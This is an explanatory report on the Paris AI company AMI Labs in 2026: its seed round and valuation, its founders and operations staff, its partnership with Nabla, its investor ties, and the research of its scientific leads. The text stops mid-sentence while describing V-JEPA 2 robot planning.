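# AMI Labs' leadership team and its Paris and Singapore offices in 2026

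## What is AMI Labs, and what did it announce in March 2026?

AMI Labs (AMI, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence) is an artificial intelligence company headquartered in Paris. Its best-known founder is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun spent 12 years at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and left at the end of 2025, partly because he disagreed with the industry's focus on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He grants that these models are useful. But he argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina (2026) reported from a conference in Paris in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

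AMI Labs was incorporated in December 2025 as PengyouCo SAS, a French simplified joint-stock company with share capital of €10,000, according to the French Tech Journal, a news site that keeps an unofficial tracker of AMI's staff and milestones. That same month, new articles of association split its one million shares into ordinary shares and preference shares with ten times the voting rights. Founders often use this structure to keep control while outsiders put in most of the money. The company changed its name to Advanced Machine Intelligence in January 2026.

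LeCun had made the plan public before the name changed. Fortune (2025) reported in mid-December that he was seeking €500 million (about $586 million) and would set up a Paris headquarters early in the new year. He had also picked a chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the French health AI company Nabla. LeCun would be executive chairman, heading the board while also having a working role in the company. The tracker lists him as starting in that post in February 2026, but he was clearly acting for AMI two months earlier.

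### The seed round

On 10 March 2026 AMI announced that it had raised $1.03 billion (about €890 million), nearly 80 per cent more than its December target. This was its seed round, a start-up's first large sale of shares to investors, and The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* ranked it as Europe's largest to date. AMI Labs' short statement, *Official launch* (2026), did not include the company's valuation. The fuller press release, which co-lead investor Cathay Innovation published as *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), valued the company at $3.50 billion (roughly €3 billion) before the new investment.

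"Pre-money" means the value that buyers and sellers put on a company before the new cash goes in. The value afterwards, the post-money valuation, is the sum of the two:

$3.50 billion + $1.03 billion = $4.53 billion

The $3.5 billion valuation excludes the $1.03 billion raised, so AMI was valued at $4.53 billion (about €3.9 billion) after the round. If all the money went into new shares, the round's investors hold about 23 per cent of the company (1.03 / 4.53). Treating $3.5 billion as the value after the round would wrongly put their stake at 29 per cent (1.03 / 3.5) and AMI's value before it at only $2.47 billion.

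Reported valuations of $3.5 billion and $4.5 billion for AMI Labs describe the same deal before and after adding the money raised, though some press reports obscure the difference. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) specifies that the $3.5 billion is "not including dollars raised". SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) describes AMI as "now valued at $3.5 billion", and The Star's *AI ‘godfather’ raises US$1bil for start-up* (2026) reports that the round "valued the start-up" at that figure, without specifying before or after. Sacra's company profile, *AMI Labs*, lists a post-money valuation of about $4.5 billion, which matches the $3.5 billion plus the $1.03 billion raised, although its total funding figure of $52 million is inconsistent with the round.

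Five investors co-led the round: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, the investment office of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Cathay already knew LeBrun because it had backed Nabla from its early days. The other backers included state investors (Singapore's Temasek, France's Bpifrance), technology and industrial groups (Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota's venture arm, the Singapore group Sea), French family holding companies, and rich individuals such as Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. SBVA (2026), an investment firm in Seoul, said it invested €30 million, about 3 per cent of the total.

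Meta did not invest in AMI, although the two companies were discussing a partnership, according to Abdullahi in *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*. LeCun told Reuters that Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses were "probably one of the shorter-term potential applications" of AMI's technology (*Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03b for alternative AI approach*, 2026).

### What the money is meant to build

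AMI wants to build world models, which are AI systems that predict how a situation will change, including as a result of actions, so that they can plan. People use the term loosely. Fei-Fei Li, founder of the rival company World Labs, called it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). LeCun defines it fairly narrowly, as something that enables an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own ...".

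His design for such a model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he developed at Meta. Suppose the system receives a video of someone throwing a ball. An encoder summarizes the opening frames as a list of numbers, which can capture where the ball is and how fast it is moving. A predictor uses that summary to estimate the summary of later frames. During training, the system also encodes the real later frames, and training adjusts it to reduce the difference between the estimated summary and the real one, so it never has to generate the frames themselves.

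The leaves behind the ball are moving too, and nobody could predict from the opening frames where each leaf will be a second later. A model that generates video has to fill in every pixel, including the leaves. A JEPA can leave them out of its summaries, because training favours summaries that the predictor can get right. Taken too far, this would produce an encoder that gives every video the same summary, which is perfectly predictable but useless, so researchers add a constraint that keeps the summaries distinct. On its home page, *Real World. Real Intelligence*, AMI makes the general argument that generative training has worked astonishingly well for language, but much of what cameras and other sensors pick up is unpredictable.

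Planning also requires the action as an input. If the predictor receives the angle and force of the throw, the system can simulate many throws and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to the target.

At the launch, LeCun said that AMI already had prototypes with "some level of common sense". In his example, published by Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), a prototype flags an event as impossible if a ball turns into a cube in mid-air or disappears. That fits the design, since the summary of what happened would differ greatly from the predicted summary. But this is LeCun's own description, and detecting an impossible event is much easier than planning a useful action.

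An October 2026 paper on a system called H-JEPA provided a better test of planning. H-JEPA stacks several JEPAs, and each level predicts further ahead than the one below and passes subgoals down to it. With three levels, success on Visual AntMaze, a simulated navigation task, rose from 18 to 73 per cent, according to The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory*. All five authors listed AMI as their affiliation, whereas most earlier papers by team members still had ties to previous employers such as Meta.

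### The leaders, and where they came from

FAIR, Meta's laboratory for fundamental AI research, is the most important previous employer of AMI's leaders. LeCun joined the company in 2013 to found the laboratory, then called Facebook AI Research, and its sites included Paris, New York and Montreal. AMI is continuing a line of work that he pursued at Meta, so FAIR's former staff are the obvious people to hire, because they have trained models of this kind before and many have worked together. Five of AMI's leaders worked at FAIR. One is LeBrun, who sold his start-up Wit.ai to Meta and then worked under LeCun, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*. A sixth leader, Laurent Solly, was Meta's vice-president for Europe.

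The table uses the job titles in the press release, except for LeCun's and Min Lin's. Those two titles, the locations and most of the previous jobs come from The French Tech Journal, whose staff list is not official.

| Name | Title at AMI | Base | Previous post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Executive chairman | Paris and New York | Chief AI scientist, Meta |
| Alexandre LeBrun | Chief executive | Paris | Head of Nabla |
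| Laurent Solly | Chief operating officer | Paris | Vice-president for Europe, Meta |
| Saining Xie | Chief science officer | New York | Researcher at Google DeepMind, and earlier at FAIR; assistant professor, New York University |
| Pascale Fung | Chief research and innovation officer | Paris | Senior director, FAIR |
| Michael Rabbat | Vice-president of world models | Montreal | Director, FAIR Montreal |
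| Min Lin | Head of AMI Singapore | Singapore | Principal research scientist, Sea |

LeCun's row needs qualifying on both location and title. The tracker lists two bases for him, but Built In places him in New York, where he is still a professor at New York University. The press release describes AMI only as "chaired by" LeCun, while The Sun Daily's *French AI startup AMI secures $1 billion for world models* (2026) calls him a non-executive chairman, which would mean he has no working role. "Executive chairman" is better supported, since it was his title in December 2025 and appears in his World Economic Forum biography, *Yann LeCun*.

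Sources differ on how many people lead AMI. The company named six leaders in its March press release, everyone in the table except Min Lin. The news agency AFP also counted six that day, LeCun and five co-founders. AMI's home page later listed seven names, including Min Lin's, without titles. Most likely, AMI has six founders and later added Min Lin, its Singapore head, to its public list of leaders. The tracker labels the original six as co-founders and Min Lin only as head of the Singapore office. Visitors to the home page could easily think there are seven founders, because the names follow a sentence about the team that founded the company.

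### Four cities and no product

At its launch, AMI said it was operating in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore "from day one". FAIR had a site in each of these cities except Singapore. AMI had about a dozen employees in March, so each office would have had a handful of people.

Investors valued AMI at $3.5 billion "before it even launches a commercial product", as IO+, a Dutch technology news site, put it. AMI calls itself a "frontier AI research lab" on its home page, promises open publications and open-source releases, and earmarked the new money for long-term research and hiring. LeCun listed manufacturers, carmakers, aerospace firms and drug companies among the near-term target customers, with domestic robots as a later possibility. Nabla, LeBrun's previous company, was the first announced partner, with preferential access to technology that AMI had yet to develop.

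LeCun said that the first models would come "quickly", but a laboratory can release a research model long before it has a product that a factory or hospital would pay for. He told AFP that the first year would go to research and development, that discussions with corporate partners could follow within six to twelve months, and that "fairly universal" intelligent systems would take three to five years.

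## How are duties divided between LeCun, LeBrun and Solly?

LeCun chairs AMI's board and sets its scientific direction, LeBrun manages the company, and Solly runs its operations. Built In reported in February 2026 that the division between LeCun and LeBrun was deliberate, as LeCun wanted to work on long-term research and leave day-to-day management to someone else. AMI has published much less about Solly. The March press release mentions only his "deep experience in global technology operations", so his duties are mostly inferred from his title.

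Under that division, LeCun would have the most say over whether AMI should switch from one kind of model to another. LeBrun would decide whether to partner with a carmaker, and Solly would make sure that the people working on the project were paid and had an office and computers. The board and the shareholders would decide whether to sell the company.

### What the titles mean in a French company

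In most companies the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him, so as executive chairman LeCun both oversees LeBrun and works alongside him. People often shorten the title to "chair" or "board chair", which leaves out his working role. LeCun's Dartmouth College biography uses both forms, with "Founder/Chair AMI Labs" at the top and "executive chairman" in the first sentence. When LeCun confirmed the company's existence on LinkedIn on 18 December 2025, he wrote, "I'm the Executive Chairman" (quoted in Bort, 2025, *Yann LeCun confirms his new ‘world model’ startup, reportedly seeks $5B+ valuation*).

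These are English business titles, and French company law uses different ones. AMI is an SAS, and the only officer the law requires an SAS to have is a *président*, who represents the company to outsiders and can sign contracts for it. A board is optional, and the articles of association determine its powers. The *président* could be LeBrun, since he manages the company, or LeCun, since French speakers often translate "chairman" as *président*. Another company could also hold the post. AMI's press release does not name its *président*, so it is unclear from the English titles who can legally bind the company.

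Wikipedia's *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, which cites the company-data site Societe.com, gives AMI's founding date as 15 December 2025 and lists it as a SASU, an SAS with a single shareholder. That would fit a new company, but dozens of investors have since bought in, so either the label is out of date or the investors hold their shares through a parent company.

At least one investor, Dana Settle, has joined the board, according to the French Tech Journal's *Investor & Team Explorer*. Settle is co-founder and managing partner of the New York firm Greycroft. Voting power may matter more than these titles. If the founders hold most of AMI's preference shares, which carry tenfold voting rights, an investor on the board can object to a plan but will struggle to defeat it in a shareholder vote.

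### LeCun's exit from Meta

LeCun announced on 19 November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year. He told the public in a Facebook post, which Channels TV (2025) quoted, and colleagues in a memo, which Bloomberg obtained for *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). Smith (2025) had written about his plans eight days earlier in *The rise of Yann LeCun*.

LeCun's position at Meta had weakened that year. Smith noted that he used to report to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, but Meta moved him under Alexandr Wang, the much younger founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI. The Decoder reported that Meta also tightened its controls on research publications, which FAIR's researchers saw as a limit on their academic freedom. Insiders said LeCun had considered leaving in mid-2025, after a reorganisation reduced his team's influence. They also described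 political differences between LeCun, who criticised the Trump administration, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who supported parts of its economic policy.

LeCun's public account was friendlier. He thanked Zuckerberg and three other executives for their support, and described AMI as a continuation of a research programme he had pursued for years with colleagues at FAIR and New York University. The two accounts are compatible, because someone can leave after losing influence and still want his former employer as a customer. LeCun has suggested that Meta could be AMI's first customer.

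According to the Dartmouth biography, LeCun was FAIR's founding director from 2013 to 2017 and Meta's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025. The AFP report carried by Channels TV says he led FAIR for 12 years, but he managed it for only about four. His job at AMI looks a lot like his later, senior scientific post at Meta, except that he also chairs the board.

LeCun explained his role by telling MIT Technology Review in January 2026, "I can do management, but I don't like doing it." He added that he "kind of hated being a director" at FAIR and thought of himself as a visionary and a scientist. *Meta's former chief scientist Yann LeCun says he hated being a manager* summarises the interview.

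LeCun's post at New York University is also a practical reason for him to be chairman rather than chief executive. He has been a professor there since 2003, including throughout his time at Meta. His professorship covers computer science, data science, neural science, and electrical and computer engineering, according to his American Academy of Arts and Sciences profile. He still teaches and supervises graduate researchers in New York, usually six hours behind AMI's headquarters, which is much easier for a chairman to do than for a chief executive.

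A weakness of this arrangement is that LeBrun, who manages AMI, might find it hard to overrule LeCun even if he has the formal authority to do so. LeBrun used to work under LeCun. Much of the early enthusiasm for AMI also came from LeCun's reputation, as Built In pointed out, so investors backed a man who does not manage the company. The problem could arise if the two disagreed about something important, such as whether to delay research to finish a product. Nothing suggests that this has happened, and their long working relationship probably makes it less likely, because each knows what the other is good at.

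### LeBrun's earlier companies

Alexandre (Alex) LeBrun studied at two French engineering schools, École Polytechnique and Télécom Paris. He has spent more than two decades building AI companies, and AMI is his fourth. The dates below come from the start-up network Aleph's *Alexandre Lebrun*.

LeBrun's first company, VirtuOz, made chatbots for businesses. Nuance, an American speech-recognition company, bought it in 2012. He then built Wit.ai, which let software developers turn ordinary sentences into instructions a program could follow. If a user said "wake me at seven", the software had to recognise a request for an alarm and pick out the time. Facebook bought Wit.ai in 2015, and LeBrun spent four years as head of engineering at FAIR.

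LeBrun's most relevant past job is probably the one he held in LeCun's laboratory, where he was in charge of the engineering work of building the software and running the computers that scientists used to test their ideas. It is relevant because AMI needs the same work done.

He later founded Nabla with Delphine Groll and Martin Raison. Nabla's software listens to a medical consultation and drafts the notes, which the doctor checks. By December 2025, more than 150 health systems and provider groups used it and the company had raised $120 million, according to Nabla's announcement of its partnership with AMI (Nabla, 2025).

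*Why Yann LeCun's Hot New AI Startup Is Targeting Healthcare* (Forbes, January 2026) called LeBrun a "seemingly unusual choice" for chief executive and took the appointment as a sign that health care would be an important market for AMI. His record is enough to explain the choice. He had sold two start-ups and knew how LeCun's researchers worked. As a founding investor and long-time adviser, LeCun had also watched him run Nabla.

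The doubts about LeBrun concern AMI's scale and the type of company it is. Its seed round was more than eight times the total Nabla had raised by then. LeBrun's three earlier companies all sold software, whereas AMI has to spend its first year on research that may not lead to a product. His main experience of that kind of work is his four years at FAIR, where he was not in charge.

### How the Nabla arrangement worked

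LeBrun could not take the job at AMI without leaving Nabla's top post, and Nabla had a good reason to want something in return. The two companies announced the outcome on 18 December 2025. It had three parts:

- LeBrun would step down as Nabla's chief executive to become chief executive of AMI. Nabla called this a "planned, board-supported transition".
- He would stay at Nabla as chairman and chief AI scientist, guiding its long-term technical strategy. Groll, the chief operating officer, would run the company day to day while the board looked for a permanent chief executive.
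- Nabla would become AMI's exclusive partner and get first access to its world models. LeBrun, still speaking as Nabla's chief executive, called this "privileged access".

TechCrunch's *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup* and Built In both described a trade in which the board supported LeBrun's move in exchange for the access. Nabla's announcement covered both the partnership and the change of leadership without presenting them as an exchange. A trade is still the most natural reading, because a board losing its founder and chief executive has some bargaining power and both companies announced everything on the same day.

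LeBrun's handover at Nabla may have taken longer than the announcement implied. On 10 March 2026, the day AMI announced its funding, a post by Nabla's three founders, *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* (Groll, Raison and Lebrun, 2026), still listed him as "Co-founder & CEO". The next day, HLTH's *AMI and Nabla Advance ‘World Models’ to Power Agentic Healthcare AI* (2026) described him as Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist. Nabla may have used an old byline, but it had no permanent replacement yet, so LeBrun may also have kept the title for longer than planned.

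In July, seven months after the announcement, Nabla hired Brian Manning as CEO, according to HIT Consultant's *Nabla Names Former Bamboo Health Executive Brian Manning as CEO* (2026). Manning was previously president and chief revenue officer of Bamboo Health, an American health technology company. LeBrun became Nabla's executive chairman and chief AI officer. Manning's sales background suits a company that wants to expand in American hospitals and has LeBrun to look after its AI.

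### What each side gained

AMI got LeCun's choice of chief executive, LeBrun, with the support of Nabla, the company LeBrun was leaving. It also gained Nabla as a partner. By July 2026, more than 100,000 clinicians used Nabla's software, which handled about 40 million patient visits a year. Those clinicians could quickly tell AMI whether a model was useful in a hospital. Nabla's announcement did not mention giving AMI patient data, so access to that data can't be counted as a benefit.

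The partnership offered Nabla a way to stand out among the many companies that now sell software for writing medical notes. Axios (2026) called it a "hedge" against Abridge, a rival with more money. LeBrun told Axios that the partners wanted to move from software that assists doctors to software that completes whole tasks by itself.

That is a big step for regulation as well as technology. A doctor can correct a draft note before it does harm, but software that acts on its own, for instance by adjusting a treatment, has no such check, so regulators expect much stronger evidence that it is safe. Nabla said that world models could help it become the first company to offer autonomous health systems that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could certify. In principle, a world model could predict how a proposed treatment would affect a patient, given their current state, and compare the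 result with other options before anyone acted.

Nabla is right that language models struggle with continuous signals such as heart rate, and a system built to predict how a situation changes could plausibly do better. Nabla also promised "deterministic" decisions, which means the same input always gives the same output. That is a weaker selling point, since developers can remove most of the randomness from a language model too, and a deterministic system can be wrong every time. The FDA would want to know how often the predictions were right, and AMI did not have a medical model to test.

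The timing is also uncertain. LeBrun expected AMI to need "about one year to get the first things we can use in the product", according to remarks quoted by Built In. Wikipedia gives an estimate of around five years before AMI has anything to sell. These estimates could refer to different things, because Nabla might test an early component long before AMI sells a finished model. But first access is worth a lot more after one year than after five, because Abridge or another rival could achieve the same result by a different method within five years.

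AMI has promised to publish its research and release open-source software, which Nabla's competitors can also use. The exclusivity in Nabla's deal with AMI can therefore only cover what AMI keeps private, or the period before it publishes. Nabla's announcement did not include a price, an end date or a list of the uses reserved for Nabla, so outsiders can't tell whether it got a lasting advantage or a few months' head start.

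As a result, Nabla lost the full-time attention of its chief executive. It kept growing without him, from more than 150 health systems in December to more than 190 in July, which suggests that Groll's team coped well with the interim period.

### The conflict of interest

LeBrun is now both AMI's chief executive and Nabla's chairman, so he has duties to both sides of a commercial relationship. Those duties would conflict if, for example, AMI developed a model that predicts how a patient's condition will change, and Abridge offered to pay more for it than Nabla does. For AMI's sake, LeBrun should want to accept the offer, or at least use it to negotiate a higher price from Nabla, but for Nabla's sake he should want to keep the model away from Abridge.

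LeBrun's financial stakes in the two companies could make this worse, though they are not public. For example, if a founder owns 20 per cent of one company and 5 per cent of its supplier, a contract that moves $1 million of value from the supplier to the company gains him $200,000 on one stake and loses him $50,000 on the other. He is $150,000 better off, and the supplier's other shareholders bear most of the cost. If the stakes were reversed, he would benefit from moving value to the supplier instead.

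A chairman would usually be the obvious person to deal with a chief executive's conflict of interest, but AMI's chairman, LeCun, invested in Nabla at its founding and advised it for years. Two of the firms that co-led AMI's seed round, Cathay Innovation and HV Capital, are also Nabla investors. Settle looks better placed to judge a contract between AMI and Nabla, since Greycroft is not among the Nabla investors named in its announcement, although that list ends with "and others".

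The usual remedy would be for LeBrun and LeCun to declare their interests and leave approval of the terms to directors with no stake in Nabla. Nabla's announcement did not mention such a procedure, but companies often agree on one privately.

The conflict of interest is easy to overstate. Both companies were open about LeBrun's two posts from the start, so AMI's investors knew about them before they invested. Fortune presented the overlap as a sign of "deep integration" between the companies, and their interests mostly coincide in the early stages, because Nabla wants AMI's models to work and AMI wants someone to try them. The conflict will become serious when AMI has a medical model that other companies want to buy.

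LeBrun's time is a more immediate concern. Manning's arrival should have reduced his workload at Nabla, yet his title there went from chairman to executive chairman. HIT Consultant wrote that he would focus "exclusively" on Nabla's AI technology, and a few lines later that he was also chief executive of AMI. "Exclusively" presumably refers only to his work within Nabla. Even so, he has working roles at two companies, one of them a billion-dollar laboratory with offices on three continents.

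### Solly's career and the operations staff

Laurent Solly is the only one of AMI's six original leaders whose background is in government and business rather than AI. He studied at Sciences Po in Paris and at the École Nationale d'Administration, the school that trained much of France's senior civil service. He then worked as chief of staff to Nicolas Sarkozy, who was interior minister before becoming president in 2007.

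Solly probably joined the TF1 broadcasting group in 2007, ran its advertising arm from 2010 and moved to Facebook, now Meta, in 2013. These dates come from VivaTech's *Laurent Solly*, his speaker biography for a Paris technology conference. French Tech Journal's *Laurent Solly* instead places him in the presidential office until 2008 and at TF1's advertising arm until 2012, before Meta. However, the financial site Zonebourse's *Laurent Solly* also gives 2013 as the year he left the advertising company, and French Tech Journal's own investor and team list gives him 12 years and 10 months at Meta, which suggests he started in early 2013.

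Solly started at Facebook as managing director for France. In 2016 he took on southern Europe, which Facebook defined to include Israel, and he became a vice-president the following year. He was vice-president for Europe from January 2025 until December, when both he and LeCun left Meta. When TechCrunch profiled AMI, it still attributed Solly's move there to "reports". AMI confirmed his post in March.

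Solly ran Facebook's French business while FAIR's Paris laboratory grew, so he knows how to support researchers inside a large company and knows the French officials and executives whom AMI may need. The French Tech Journal credits him with a central role in building the Paris site into the largest AI laboratory outside the United States. That ranking is hard to accept without a definition of "largest", and the scientists deserve most of the credit for the research.

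A chief operating officer usually handles what a company needs to function, such as offices, contracts, recruitment, security and budgets. Having offices in four countries makes this work unusually complicated for a company of AMI's size, because France, the United States, Canada and Singapore each have their own rules on employment, tax and work visas. A researcher who moves from New York to Paris, for example, may need a new contract, a visa and a different pension.

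Time differences also make coordination difficult. When it is 9 a.m. in New York and Montreal, it is usually 3 p.m. in Paris and 9 or 10 p.m. in Singapore. Paris can meet with North America or Singapore during office hours, but the four offices are never all open at once during a normal working day. Teams that share a model or a set of computers need clear written handovers and need to know who can make decisions while the others are asleep. Solly has relevant experience running a business across several countries, though Facebook had far more staff.

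The French Tech Journal's staff list, in a version from June 2026, has four people under operations:

| Name | Post | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Sean Nguyen | Director of operations | New York |
| Aurélia Bortone-Bouvet | Chief of staff | Paris |
| Léopold Treppoz | Chief of staff to the chief executive | Paris |
| Felix Naepels | Head of IT | Paris |

Some of them may not report to Solly. Nguyen works in LeCun's office and used to support him at Meta, and Treppoz's title links him to LeBrun. Treppoz previously co-founded Mediflash, a staffing platform for health workers, according to French Tech Journal's *Léopold Treppoz*. Bortone-Bouvet works on AMI's partnerships with industry. She previously led AI projects for large companies at Boston Consulting Group, according to French Tech Journal's *Aurélia Bortone-Bouvet*. Naepels, who is building AMI's IT systems, does the work that falls most clearly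 within a chief operating officer's usual duties.

The list puts Christophe Tcheng, the vice-president of engineering, with the researchers. He was an engineering director at Meta and, before that, a vice-president at American Express Global Business Travel, according to French Tech Journal's *Christophe Tcheng*. His job probably overlaps with Solly's wherever research depends on computing equipment.

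### Earlier ties to investors

Several of AMI's investors knew its leaders before the seed round. Denis Barrier, the head of Cathay Innovation, said his first discussion with LeBrun about AMI "wasn't a pitch" but a conversation between partners who already trusted each other. The table lists the clearest cases, taken from Nabla's list of investors, Built In and the French Tech Journal.

| Investor | Part in the round | Tie to AMI's leaders |
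|---|---|---|
| Cathay Innovation | Co-lead | Investor in Nabla |
| HV Capital | Co-lead | Investor in Nabla |
| Hiro Capital | Co-lead | LeCun was an adviser |
| Alpha Intelligence Capital | Participant | LeCun and Pascale Fung are advisers |
| 20VC | Participant | Partner Julien Codorniou met LeBrun about 20 years ago and invested in Nabla |

Three of the five co-leads therefore had a tie to LeCun or LeBrun. Hiro had another link to Meta through Nick Clegg, a Hiro partner and Meta's former president of global affairs. There may be smaller ties as well. The French Tech Journal lists Treppoz on the team at daphni, a French investment firm that also took part, but the publication's separate biography of him mentions other investment jobs and not daphni.

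These relationships help explain how AMI could raise so much money within three months of its founding. Investors had no sales to examine, so they had to judge the people, and those who had worked with LeBrun or LeCun knew the most about them. Cathay had a legitimate reason to invest in LeBrun again because it had seen how he handled a board, hired staff and spent money.

Investors in the same round normally pay the same price, so the ties are not evidence that AMI's friends got a better deal. The round also included Greycroft and Bezos Expeditions, for which the French Tech Journal lists no earlier connection to the founders. The journal's full list has 71 entries: 11 corporate and institutional investors, 22 venture firms and 38 individuals. Some entries overlap. Jeff Bezos, for example, appears both by name and through his firm. Most entries have no stated tie. One French firm, Serena,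 came across AMI through LeCun's LinkedIn posts about open-source software.

LeCun's advisory roles raise a separate question, mainly for the funds. If a fund asks him which AI companies look promising and then buys shares in his own company, its investors may wonder how independent the advice was. The fund can address this by excluding him from the decision. The French Tech Journal does not report how Hiro or Alpha Intelligence Capital handled this, or whether either pays him, so the listings alone cannot show that he influenced their investments.

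Such commitments can become awkward. In July 2026, a new venture firm, Extelligence Invest, named LeCun as one of two "non-managing" general partners, a role that would have tied him to the fund without making him responsible for running it. About eight hours later, its website was offline, LeCun had withdrawn and the fund had collapsed. *Yann LeCun's VC fund Extelligence collapses in hours* (Dina, 2026) reported that the stated reason was undisclosed "exclusive relationships" with other funds. Nobody publicly named those funds, so there is no basis for linking the collapse to AMI's investors. LeCun's spokesperson had confirmed his involvement before the news came out, which makes a misunderstanding about his role unlikely.

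### The three posts by December 2026

No report of a change in any of the three posts at AMI had emerged by early December 2026, although the evidence is more recent for some than for others. The Dartmouth biography still listed LeCun as executive chairman in September. On 2 October, Constantin (2026) called AMI "his Paris company" in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, an article about LeCun's criticism of other AI leaders, but did not give his title.

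LeBrun was still AMI's chief executive on 21 July, when Nabla announced Manning's appointment. The June staff list is the latest confirmation that Solly was chief operating officer. A chief operating officer can leave a private company without much press coverage, so his position is the least certain of the three, but the French business press would probably have reported the departure of a co-founder who used to run Meta in Europe.

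## Who leads the research, and how much of the team came from Meta?

Three scientists lead AMI's research alongside LeCun: Saining Xie in New York, Pascale Fung in Paris and Michael Rabbat in Montreal. All three used to work at FAIR, although Xie had left years before.

### Xie's work on images

Xie, the chief science officer, studies how computers can turn images into useful summaries. He writes on his homepage that he spent four years as a researcher at FAIR in Menlo Park, California, and later worked at Google DeepMind on the team behind the image generator Nano Banana. He finished his doctorate in 2018 and moved to New York University in 2023, according to Innovators Under 35, an awards programme for young researchers, so he was at FAIR between those years. Some profiles introduce him only as a former Google DeepMind researcher. He planned to be on leave from the university in the spring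 and summer of 2026.

Xie's best-known work is the diffusion transformer, which he and William Peebles published in 2023. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step. Xie and Peebles used a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to remove the noise. Peebles went on to lead Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which Xie lists among the systems built on their design.

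AMI Labs argues that generative models do not work well on data from cameras and other sensors, so this background may seem odd for its chief scientist, but a later paper from his university group is closer to what the company does. Diffusion models usually work on a compressed copy of each image, made by a network trained only to compress and restore images. The copy keeps colours and edges but very little about what the picture shows. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced that network with DINOv2, an existing network trained to summarise the content of images. They left DINOv2 unchanged and trained only a decoder to turn its summaries back into pixels.

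A simple classifier using DINOv2's summaries identified the main object in 84.5 per cent of test images, against about 8 per cent with the usual compressed copies. The restored images were also slightly better, with an FID of 0.49 against 0.62. FID measures how far a set of images differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Generating new images failed at first because the diffusion model's layers were narrower than the summaries, which had 768 numbers for each patch of the image. Doubling the number of layers did not help, but widening them did. The finished system scored an FID of 1.51, or 1.13 with a weaker second model guiding it.

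Xie's group showed that a network trained to capture an image's meaning can also keep the detail needed to redraw it, which many researchers had assumed was impossible. The result is useful to AMI Labs, whose models predict summaries of this kind. But DINOv2 describes only still images, so it cannot predict what will happen if a robot pushes a cup.

Xie has also worked on video with LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs. Their *Cambrian-S* (2025) trained language models in four stages, the last on spatial questions about video. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 67.5 on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding. The paper also introduced two harder tests, which have proved less reliable. *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) describes a program that solves one of them almost perfectly, even though it looks at each frame separately and has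 no memory or language model. The other test involves counting the different objects in a video, and Cambrian-S's method for it relied on the camera never returning to a room. The criticism does not apply to the VSI-Bench score, but it shows that a model can easily appear to understand space when it does not.

### Fung's work on wearable assistants

Fung, the chief research and innovation officer, was a senior director at FAIR and is a chair professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Her background is in language research, and since 2019 she has studied chatbots' tendency to make things up. Her main project in recent years, first at FAIR and now at AMI, is an assistant for smart glasses and other wearable devices, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, an edited Chinese version of a talk she gave in July 2026.

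In her case, "human-centred AI" means that the machine helps a person act. Her example is a visitor who has never used a ticket machine in the Paris metro. The glasses capture what the visitor sees, so the assistant can work out the goal, break the task into steps and explain each one. It should also remember the visit so that it doesn't explain the task again next time.

Such an assistant has to watch continuously without using much power. The usual vision-language model, which answers questions about images, is badly suited to this because it has to generate an answer word by word before anyone can tell whether the scene has changed. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor et al., 2025), with Fung as last author, presents a model that predicts a summary of the answer instead. If asked what will happen when someone flips a light switch, the model could answer "the lamp is turned off" or "room will go dark".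 These share no words, but their summaries lie close together, so the model only has to predict one region. A small decoder turns the summary into words when needed.

VL-JEPA did better than a word-by-word model at captioning and classification when both used the same training data and vision encoder, and it had about half as many trainable parameters. Decoding only when there was a noticeable change in the summary cut the number of decoding operations by a factor of about 2.85, with similar quality.

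The table compares VL-JEPA with the largest version of Perception Encoder, an earlier model that matches images to text. Neither model was trained on these tests.

| Test | VL-JEPA | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight video classification sets | 52.5% | 44.7% |
| Average of eight video search sets | 63.7% | 58.1% |
| Naming the current step of a task (CrossTask) | 64.5% | 40.3% |
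| Naming a general human action (Kinetics-400) | 64.8% | 76.4% |

VL-JEPA's clearest advantage over Perception Encoder is in recognising steps, the skill that the metro example needs. But it trained on a huge collection of how-to videos, so some of that advantage may come from the data rather than the design.

### Rabbat's work on robot planning

Rabbat, the vice-president of world models, directed FAIR's Montreal site and spent more than 11 years as a professor at McGill University. His work is the closest to what AMI says it is building. He was one of two contacts for FAIR's V-JEPA 2 model. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes using the model to plan a real robot arm's movements.

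They trained it in two stages. First, they trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video with parts hidden, and it learned to predict summaries of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm and a record of the arm's movements. The predictor learned how an action changes the summary of the scene.

To plan, the system receives a photograph of the desired result and looks for the actions *a* that make this distance as small as possible:

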